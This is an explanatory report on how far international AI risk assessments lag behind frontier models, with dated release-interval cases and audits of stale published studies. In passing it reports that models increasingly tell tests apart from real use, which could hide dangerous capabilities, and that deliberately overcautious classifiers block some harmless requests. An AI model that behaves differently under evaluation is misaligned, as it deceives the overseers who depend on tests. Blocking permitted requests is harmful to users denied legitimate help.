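# The lag between frontier AI capabilities and international risk assessments based on published evidence

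## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Governments can consult two standing scientific surveys of artificial intelligence (AI). The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain hosted in 2023. The other survey comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. For both, experts assess what researchers and companies have already made public, without running experiments of their own. They then tell governments what AI systems can do, what could go wrong, and how certain those judgments are.

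Relying on published evidence delays the assessments. A company builds a model and uses it in-house before selling it. Outside researchers then need time to test it and write up their findings, and the international writers need longer still to read, draft and review. By the time a minister opens the finished report, the company may well have a stronger model. How much this delay matters depends partly on what governments asked the two bodies to do.

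### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and resolved to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of them. The UK government immediately commissioned a report, which it described in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would chair the report, which would summarise the best existing research "rather than producing new material" and make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

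The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for deciding what goes into the first report. The participating governments nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice per report and comments on drafts but has no veto. The chair sets the scope, picks the writers and has final say over the text. A nominee who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection noted in a footnote or appendix. The rules also allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too quickly to wait for peer review. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on membership, the nominees also take the findings back to their own countries.

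Seventy-five experts worked on the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which was presented to the Seoul summit in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025. It had 96 contributors, including nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). China and the United States each had one nominee.

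The second full edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) appeared on 3 February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025. It had a writing team of more than 30, and over 100 experts contributed in all. The 2025 edition had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but the new one covers only "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the report with less material that ages slowly.

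The project still has no permanent host. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) commits Britain to providing the secretariat until the participating countries find one. It also states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, but the writers were free to ignore their comments, which is presumably what the British government meant.

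### The UN panel

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, created the panel on 26 August 2025. It has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They must disclose conflicts of interest before appointment and throughout their term. Their main duty is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI, covering only civilian uses. They present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments that the same resolution established.

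An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and Russia and Iran have one each. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

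The panel then worked fast. Its members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and on 1 July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a Preliminary Report, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in New York that May. Between annual reports, the panel can issue thematic briefs. It issued the first in September 2026 and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

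The two bodies are formally separate but share many people. Besides Bengio, the UN panel includes two senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf), a writer of the 2025 edition (Hoda Heidari) and India's nominee to that edition's advisory panel (Balaraman Ravindran). The UN's nominee to the same advisory panel, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* also cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, including on central points such as the weakness of outside safety testing. A claim that appears in both documents may therefore not be two independent findings.

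### No power to compel or to test

Neither body can make companies disclose information, and neither has a mandate to test models. The Safety Report has these limits because its Bletchley commission covers only existing research. The report's secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, but the 2024 rules give the secretariat administrative work, such as collating comments and organising meetings.

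Resolution 79/325 lets the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI form working groups and "consult informally with external experts", but it too places no duty on any company or state to answer them. The panel has no laboratory and little money. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and one private fund. The panel states in its *FAQ* that it will not set rules or enforce standards.

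The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that developers know their own systems and largely design the safety tests for them. Although the law now requires some disclosures, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that without independent assessment of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The *FAQ* also describes the panel as an "early-warning system", but it can warn early only in the sense that it can notice the meaning of published results before governments do. Because it may only synthesise existing research, it has no way of its own to learn about a capability that nobody has yet reported.

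According to Mila, co-chairs Bengio and Ressa believe the ban on recommendations protects the panel, because if it told governments what to do, they would be more inclined to treat the panel's science as politics.

### What the evidence consists of

Both bodies mostly assess frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, whether or not they have been released. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike one that only reads X-rays. A frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary model by 2026, so a finding about "frontier AI" means little without a date.

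Much of the evidence comes from preprints and system cards. A preprint is a research paper released before peer review, so others can read the results sooner but without the usual outside check. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests, usually published at release. System cards appear quickly and sometimes include tests that no outsider could have run, but the developer has a commercial interest in the model it is reporting on.

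Ordinary benchmarks (standardised tests for AI) can no longer separate the leading models once they all score near the top, which makes it hard to compare models over time. The UN panel notes that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability score, so that harder tests can still rank models that score near the top on easier ones.

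A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that, for certain software tasks, the time horizon of leading systems has been doubling every four to seven months.

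### Why rivals would want the same document, and why its age matters

Most countries cannot check claims about frontier models for themselves. According to the UN panel, the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China held 15%, and even many advanced economies lack the staff to assess the most capable systems. Countries without this capacity hear about AI from companies selling products and from governments with their own interests. Digital Watch reported in *Guterres convenes global UN panel of 40 experts to assess AI risks* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, argued at the panel's first meeting for pooling knowledge more broadly because no country, company or field of research sees the whole picture alone.

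A shared assessment is also useful to the United States and China. If American officials told Chinese officials that a certain kind of model was dangerous and that both sides should hold back, the Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a ruse to slow them down. American officials would have the same reason to suspect a Chinese warning. A finding from a group that includes scientists from both countries is harder to dismiss as a ruse. It doesn't determine what anyone should do or let either country verify what the other is building, but it can settle some factual disputes so that talks can focus on the remaining disagreements.

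In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. The Safety Report lets governments nominate advisers but leaves the wording to its chair. The UN General Assembly appoints the scientists on the UN panel, but governments then have no role in the text. Neither arrangement has satisfied everyone. The United States is not among the nominating countries listed in the 2026 Safety Report and, as the Inquirer reported, has objected to the UN panel.

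A shared assessment helps two rivals only while both believe it describes the models they are arguing about, so its age matters. If task lengths double every four to seven months, a leading model that is one year newer can handle tasks roughly three to eight times as long. An agreement based on a year-old assessment could be too lax or irrelevant, and a party that wants to withdraw can argue that the facts have changed, and may well be right.

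An old report also hurts some readers more than others. Governments with frontier developers on their territory can call them or arrange to test their models, while other governments have only the report. One of the UN panel's stated purposes is to make access to information more equal, and delay undermines this by favouring the states that were already ahead. However, the Preliminary Report's findings on how few of the world's 7,000 languages AI systems serve well, or on the concentration of chip production, will probably remain accurate for longer than a statement about what an AI agent can do unsupervised.

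### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies use the term "evidence dilemma" for the position this puts governments in, though their emphasis differs slightly. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems are improving quickly, while evidence about their risks is "slow to emerge and difficult to assess". They warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave their societies exposed. They give the dilemma as the reason for their narrower scope, since it is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest.

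The UN panel's summary focuses on the second failure. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions, but by the time it exists "it might be too late to make them". The panel's chapter on governance is closer to the earlier wording and cites the Safety Report for it. It says governments must decide now with insufficient scientific grounding, or wait and perhaps lose the chance to intervene. Even so, the panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists ways to get better evidence sooner, including tests in changing, realistic environments, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring of systems after release. This work falls to developers, researchers and governments, and the panel can only recommend the evidence to its readers once somebody has produced it.

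Evidence is slow to arrive partly because effects on society, such as changes in employment, take time to happen and then to measure. Test results arrive much sooner, but Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system turns out to be in practice. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves.

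Even if Bengio's teams could publish the morning after the last useful study appeared, governments would still face the dilemma, because the studies themselves would trail the models. Drafting and review add to the delay. This happened with the first full edition, when OpenAI announced results from a much stronger model, o3, after the writing had ended. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written, and pointed out that policymakers will often have to weigh imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence. At the time, there was no public information about how o3 performed in the real world.

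## How long capabilities exist inside companies before the public sees them

The delay begins while developers are training, testing and using models that they have not released to the public. The release interval is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its public release. During that interval, the only outsiders who can study the model are testers the company invites, so an international report has little independent evidence to cite. Companies seldom publish the date of first use, so anyone measuring the interval has to rely on the few cases where they did, or start from the first public sign that the model existed.

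### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and work as an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies, called snapshots or checkpoints, which can behave differently from each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model that spring, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic tested the model itself and also gave it to outside groups, including government organisations.

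Staff often start working with a model before its training has ended. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis revised in May 2026, collects passages from system cards that describe this. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and more of them adopted it over time. It used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before release, and OpenAI did the same with a pre-final version of GPT-5.5. The quoted passages give no dates, but they show that the lag shouldn't be measured from the end of training, because a model may have been doing real work for weeks by then.

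After using a model internally, a company can release it to everyone or first give selected organisations limited access. Unclear safety test results can lengthen the wait. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with added safeguards. But a safety check can also be quick. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage the company's own systems, which it had not done with any earlier model.

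Building safeguards took much longer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, it said it had spent the past few months on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers those requests instead. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

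Scarce computing power can also slow a release. Anthropic could not predict demand for Fable 5 and limited how long subscribers could use it at no extra cost. Governments can also intervene, even after a launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and later restored it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 only after the US government had approved it and lifted export controls.

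### The dated cases

GPT-4 is the best-known historical case. OpenAI had trained it by August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. When ChatGPT introduced the public to this kind of AI in November 2022, OpenAI therefore already had a much stronger model. Pistillo, citing OpenAI's system card, writes that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before release. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration.

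OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024, too late for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. That announcement is the only public starting point for measuring how long OpenAI had the model before its release, which Epoch AI dates to 16 April 2025. The four months in between are a minimum, since OpenAI must have had the model before it could announce results.

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind reached the same level with a version of its Gemini model. Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad* reported that OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei and chief executive Sam Altman did not expect to release anything so good at mathematics for several months. Another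 OpenAI researcher, Jerry Tworek, later said to expect a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder. OpenAI thus planned to release a successor to that model, so the interval between the result and public release has no clear end.

That capability was probably new when the public heard of it. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a team of three had started the project only a few months before the contest. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that people at leading companies usually know the state of the art months before anyone else, but that this result was brand new.

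Claude Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. Anthropic made an early version available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against general release and offered the model only for defensive work, to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept entirely from the public. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 by June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

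Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had found no safeguards sufficient less than three months before it began selling a public version. However, Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model. In November Anthropic still offered Mythos 5.2, which has fewer of these blocks, only to vetted organisations. The hacking skills that caused the original restriction had therefore existed for more than eight months without being released to the public. This matters for the international reports because cyberattacks and biological weapons are among the risks they are supposed to assess.

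OpenAI's models of summer 2026 reached the public faster. On 1 August, Willison (2026) wrote about solutions to ten long-standing mathematical problems by "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". GPT-6 Astra came out about five weeks later, in the same week as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), published on 8 September.

By then OpenAI had a better internal model. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), also dated 8 September, presents the model's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The model had been in training only since late August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). OpenAI set it to work on the problem after hearing rumours on 1 September, and up to 10,000 copies working as agents found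 the proof on 5 September.

The same model wrote the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

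| Model | Earliest dated sign of the model | Access for outsiders | Interval | Disclosed or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training complete by August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | 6 months inside; about 7 months after training | 6 months disclosed; 7 months inferred |
| o3 | Results announced in December 2024 | General release, 16 April 2025 | At least 4 months | Inferred |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Result announced in July 2025 | Successor planned | "Several months" | Plan disclosed; actual interval unknown |
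| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | Selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 42 days | Disclosed |
| Mythos-class capability | Internal use from 24 February 2026 | General release of Fable 5, with safeguards, 9 June 2026 | 105 days | Inferred, since Fable 5 is a different model |
| GPT-6 Astra | Results public by 1 August 2026 | General release, early September 2026 | At least 5 weeks | Inferred |
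| OpenAI's mathematics model | At work on open problems from 1 September 2026 | None by 6 October 2026 | At least 35 days | Inferred from disclosed dates |

The intervals in the table fall from seven months to five weeks, but they are not directly comparable because they start from different events. The longer GPT-4 figure runs from the end of training, while the Astra figure runs from the day OpenAI chose to show some results. If OpenAI's staff had been using Astra since the spring, its interval would be about as long as GPT-4's.

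### Models and versions missing from the table

A company can use a model internally for its whole life without ever mentioning it. Pistillo includes this possibility in his definition of internal deployment, the usual term for a developer's own use of its models. Such a model would have the longest interval but could never appear in a table like this one. Companies mention other internal models only in passing. In February 2026, OpenAI said that it had run an internal model on research-level mathematics, and that an internal model had formally proved a physics formula proposed by GPT-5.2. Neither statement is enough to calculate an interval.

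The cases that companies publicise are also an unrepresentative sample. Four of the seven rows involve mathematics or a test score that a company wanted people to see. Mathematics suits publicity because outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. A company whose internal model was unusually good at improving other AI models, or at persuading people, would have much less reason to announce it, and outsiders would have no comparable way to check the claim.

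The version released to the public may also differ from the one that was announced. In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI tested the model in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* Different computing budgets or different problems could explain part of the gap. But if the December version was stronger, the public still did not have that capability four months later, and the interval in the table is too short.

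Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before Anthropic published the system card. Most of the results in the card come from the final snapshot, so some of the capabilities it describes may have been less than 42 days old at publication.

### How far ahead the internal models are

No reliable average seems to exist for how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Some people who follow the companies guess about six months, without much confidence. Research on internal deployment has focused on safety and oversight instead. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues note that outsiders cannot tell whether internal systems go through the same tests as released ones, and warn that companies may discover a system's flaws only after it has failed, when staff already depend on it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose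 About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose that developers report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models, partly to comply with new laws that require some of this reporting. If developers did this and included dates, others could calculate the lead.

*OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, describes the best single measurement, a chart that OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes proof. On a selection of open mathematics problems, the internal model succeeded up to about 48% of the time, nearly three times the best rate of Astra, the new public model. The public was therefore already well behind when Astra came out, though OpenAI chose the problems and the internal model's lead may not be as large outside mathematics.

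The best public model can be months old even if a company releases each model soon after first using it internally. Suppose a company uses each model internally for six weeks before releasing it, and releases a new one every three months. Counting from first internal use, the best public model is six weeks old on release day and about four and a half months old just before the next release. In general, this age ranges from the period of internal use before release to that period plus the time between releases. To keep the public up to date, a company would have to release models quickly and often. Even a few months can matter, since Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

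### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

Companies need revenue, which comes mostly from models that customers can use. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, including current and former staff of leading developers, and asked what companies would do with models that could speed up AI research. Ten brought up financial pressure as a reason to release them. One, a start-up founder, said that holding a model back is expensive when a company has to raise another $20 billion every year and show its investors growing revenue.

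Rivalry also makes companies talk about models they are not ready to sell. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the effort was prompted by rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, one of them with the involvement of its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI published its proof three days after finding it. Such publicity lets governments know that a capability exists, but independent researchers still cannot test the model for risks.

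Several reasons to hold models back have grown stronger as models have improved. In the interviews, 12 researchers said that a released model could help competitors. Ten pointed to limited computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do its own research. One of them guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1 million in salaries. Six raised security, including the risk that others would copy the model by training on its answers. Anthropic evidently shares this worry, since one of Fable 5's classifiers looks for such copying.

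*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public use, because when a company's best model helps build the next one, decisions that outsiders cannot examine shape what the public gets and when. A group of mathematicians who advise AI companies has a similar concern about their own field. According to Constantin, the group's guidelines of 29 September 2026 asked companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because this could create a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else. OpenAI, which said it had drawn on the group's advice, published its 722 manuscripts a week later.

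Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Twenty gave a clear answer about models that could do AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. By "internal" they generally meant closed to the public and to customers, so some governments might still have access. These are forecasts by a small group, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, perhaps those with the strongest interest in the subject.

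Companies' behaviour since then has only partly matched the forecast. Anthropic had a strong safety reason to keep Mythos-class models to itself, but it sold one to the public within four months of first using that model's predecessor. OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after first showing what it could do. For general-purpose models, commercial pressure has so far outweighed the reasons to wait. Security concerns have prevailed for a narrower set of skills, mainly hacking and some biology, which are available only to vetted organisations. One researcher in the interviews predicted a related arrangement, in which companies keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained from it.

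None of the dated cases shows a company withholding a finished model mainly to keep a research advantage. This is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because a company with such a model would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

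## How far published studies trail the models on the market

Once a company has released a model, anyone who can pay for access can test it. The study lag is the time between that release and the publication of a study that tests the model. The international reports have this lag too, because they rely on published studies. The results of three 2026 audits of the research literature look hard to reconcile: about ten points on a capability index, about nine months, and about a year and a half.

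### From choosing a model to publishing the article

A study starts to go out of date when the researchers choose a model to test. Some choose the best one on sale, while others choose a cheaper one, the free version of a chatbot, or whatever an earlier study used. They run their tests, analyse the results and write them up. They can then post a preprint at once, send the paper to a journal or conference and wait, or do both, as many do.

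Journal articles are delayed by the search for referees, late reviews, rounds of revision and the production queue. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) puts the total wait at months to years and lists computer science among the slower fields. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses typical times from submission to publication of 97 days for scientific reasoning, 155 for coding, 189 for medicine and 231 for education. Conferences are usually quicker, but *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) found that, of the computer-science preprints that were later formally published, nearly half went to journals and only about a third to conferences.

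*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) lists one team that put its questions to GPT-4o on 25 October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, almost 16 months later. The team was still revising the article in November 2025 but did not run the model again.

Another group unintentionally ran something close to a controlled experiment on publication delay. In September 2025 it tested the same three models on two sets of Persian-language medical board exams, and it published both articles in the same journal. The article on internal medicine appeared in December, when GPT-5 had been out for 118 days, and the one on surgery appeared the following May, when GPT-5 had been out for 274 days. Writing and publishing must account for nearly all of the five-month difference.

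Preprints can be published without waiting for journal review. One team posted its tests of Claude Fable 5 on biomedical problems 33 days after the model's launch, even though Anthropic had suspended access for part of that time.

### How far behind the best public model

Gringras and Salahshoor carried out the largest of the three audits, which they first posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303. An AI model then read the titles and abstracts and picked out 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code. For each paper, the researchers subtracted the ECI score of the strongest model tested from that of the best public model at the time of the tests. They had the necessary scores for 12,668 papers.

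The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are one major version and one product tier apart. About one paper in six had tested the best public model. The gap grew by roughly four points a year, so researchers were moving to newer models more slowly than companies were releasing them.

These figures depend heavily on an assumption about when the tests took place. Of the 4,757 papers with usable full-text data, only 18.4% state a test date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assume 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Assuming 365 days for the undated papers lowers the overall median to 3.83. This is close to 3.52, so a year may be the more accurate assumption, especially since 180 days covers little more than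 a journal's handling time. But the dated papers may also have a smaller gap because researchers who record their test dates choose models more carefully.

If they assume no delay, the median rises to 14.84 points. Almost nobody tests a model on publication day, but this version is useful because it compares the tested model with the best one on sale when the paper comes out, which is the comparison that matters to someone reading it that day.

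The other weak point is that many papers say they tested "ChatGPT" without naming a version. The audit treats these as tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak model from 2023. If the researchers had used the strongest model ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median would be only 2.21 points. Leaving out every paper with an unversioned mention gives 7.49. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 189 such papers whose full text did identify the model. In 119 of them the real model was closer to the frontier than the assumed one, and in none was it further away. The headline figure of 10.45 is therefore probably too high, although the gap stayed positive and kept growing under every assumption about dates that they tried.

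The audit cannot show that a better model would have changed any particular result, because nobody reran the experiments. But a report writer who relies on abstracts could easily mistake an old result about one model for a current fact about AI. The researchers estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. Many recent models can also reason at length before answering, which often improves their results, but only 21.2% of the full texts reporting tests of such models disclose whether this feature was on.

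### Nine months, and which claims survive them

Iacono audited 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, counting the days from the release of the newest model in each study to the study's appearance. The median was 281 days, or about nine months, and the range was 11 to 939 days. In 35 of the 40 cases, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the tested models. Only three teams had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor.

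The newest model in each study had a median age of 395 days across the 25 journal articles and 56 days across the 14 preprints. In the remaining study, a report by OpenAI, it was 49 days old. But preprints can also rely on old evidence. In three that went online on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

Forty papers are too few to describe a whole field, and Iacono picked them for variety rather than at random. Iacono also coded them alone, with an AI model's help, and produced the paper in two days. The method also understates the lag for some studies, because it uses the age of the newest model tested, even if the team ran most of its tests on an older model and added the new one at the end.

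The paper's more durable contribution is its distinction between a model's age and what Iacono calls claim currency, meaning how well a conclusion holds after models and the products around them change. Scores, rankings and statements that AI can or cannot do something go out of date fastest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and GPT-5 solved 74.9%, though the two results came from different test setups. Claims about how a product behaves, such as which requests it refuses, can become false whenever the developer changes the product, even if its name stays the same.

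It is harder to judge how long findings about the kinds of mistakes models make will stay valid, because a mistake can persist while the overall score improves. Findings about people and institutions, such as whether students learn more or doctors trust the answers, usually stay valid longest, though they still depend somewhat on the model. A government may therefore learn more about the present from a two-year-old study of how doctors use a chatbot than from a test score from last winter.

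Iacono asks authors to do six things:

1. State which kind of claim they are making.
2. Record the exact model, its settings and the test dates.
3. When a journal accepts the paper, list the relevant models released since the tests.
4. If a claim is important and likely to change, choose a small set of revealing cases in advance and run them on a newer model.
5. Publish the new results as a dated addition and leave the original analysis intact.
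6. Decide what will trigger the next review, and write that a given model achieved a given score on a given date, rather than that "LLMs" achieve it.

Nobody has yet tested whether different reviewers would sort claims the same way, or whether a small rerun predicts the outcome of a full one. Readers can use the framework to decide which results to doubt first, but not to determine when a result will be out of date.

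### A lag that keeps growing

Medicine has the most detailed record over time. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, the main index of medical research. About half of the records, 5,775, named a model in the title or abstract whose release the researchers could date. For each of these, they counted the quarters between the release of the newest model named and the study's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

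Part of that rise occurs because developers stop updating some families of models. Each quarter after that, new studies of the family are another quarter behind, so the lag would grow even if researchers never changed which families they studied. To estimate this growth, Bin Tareaf and colleagues held each family's share of the studies at its 2023 level and let the lag within each family change as it actually did. The mean lag would then have reached 10.92 quarters, or nearly three years, by mid-2026.

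The actual lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, compared with 0.753 in this imaginary case. Researchers' moves to newer models therefore cancelled about 56% of the drift (1 − 0.329/0.753), so they were updating at little more than half the speed needed to keep the lag constant.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues deliberately chose a dating method that favors a shorter lag. They date a study that names GPT-4 by the latest GPT-4 release available at publication, even if the researchers used an earlier one. When they instead assumed the earliest release in each family, the lag grew about twice as fast. They also identified models by matching words in titles and abstracts, and PubMed covers computer science only partially.

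### Why the three figures differ

| Audit | Papers measured | What it compares | Typical result | Includes the wait for publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 from several fields | Strongest model tested and best public model, at the time of the tests | 10.45 ECI points (median) | No |
| Iacono | 40, chosen for variety | Release of the newest model tested and appearance of the study | 281 days (median) | Yes |
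| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 in medicine | Latest release of the newest model family named and publication of the study | 6.08 quarters (mean, spring 2026) | Only partly |

If a paper published in January 2026 reported July 2025 tests of a model released in January 2025, Iacono would call the model a year old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues would count four quarters, or fewer if the developer had updated that model family in the meantime. Gringras and Salahshoor would ignore everything after July and measure how much better the best public model was in that month, so their gap would be zero if the tested model was still the best.

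The medical figure is also a mean, so very old models raise it. Studies that named GPT-3.5 or just "ChatGPT" had a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for studies that named GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. At the recent pace of about 14 ECI points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The match with Iacono's nine months is a coincidence, because Iacono's figure includes the wait for publication.

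### Slow publishing or an old model?

Faster journals or more preprints would fix the lag if journals cause most of it, but if researchers choose models that are already old when their studies begin, the results will still be out of date even when they are published sooner.

The 746 papers with known test dates and ECI scores show the role of model choice most clearly, because journal delays cannot affect their gap. At least a quarter of them tested the best public model, while a quarter tested models that trailed it by 12.63 points or more. A gap of 12.63 points is the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against subtracting one of their medians from another to find the effect of peer review, because the medians rest on different assumptions and partly on different papers.

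They also found 4,014 papers that tested a model even though the same developer already sold a stronger one of about the same age. This is weaker evidence that researchers economise than it appears, because 2,588 of these cases pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and many of those result from the assumption about unversioned "ChatGPT".

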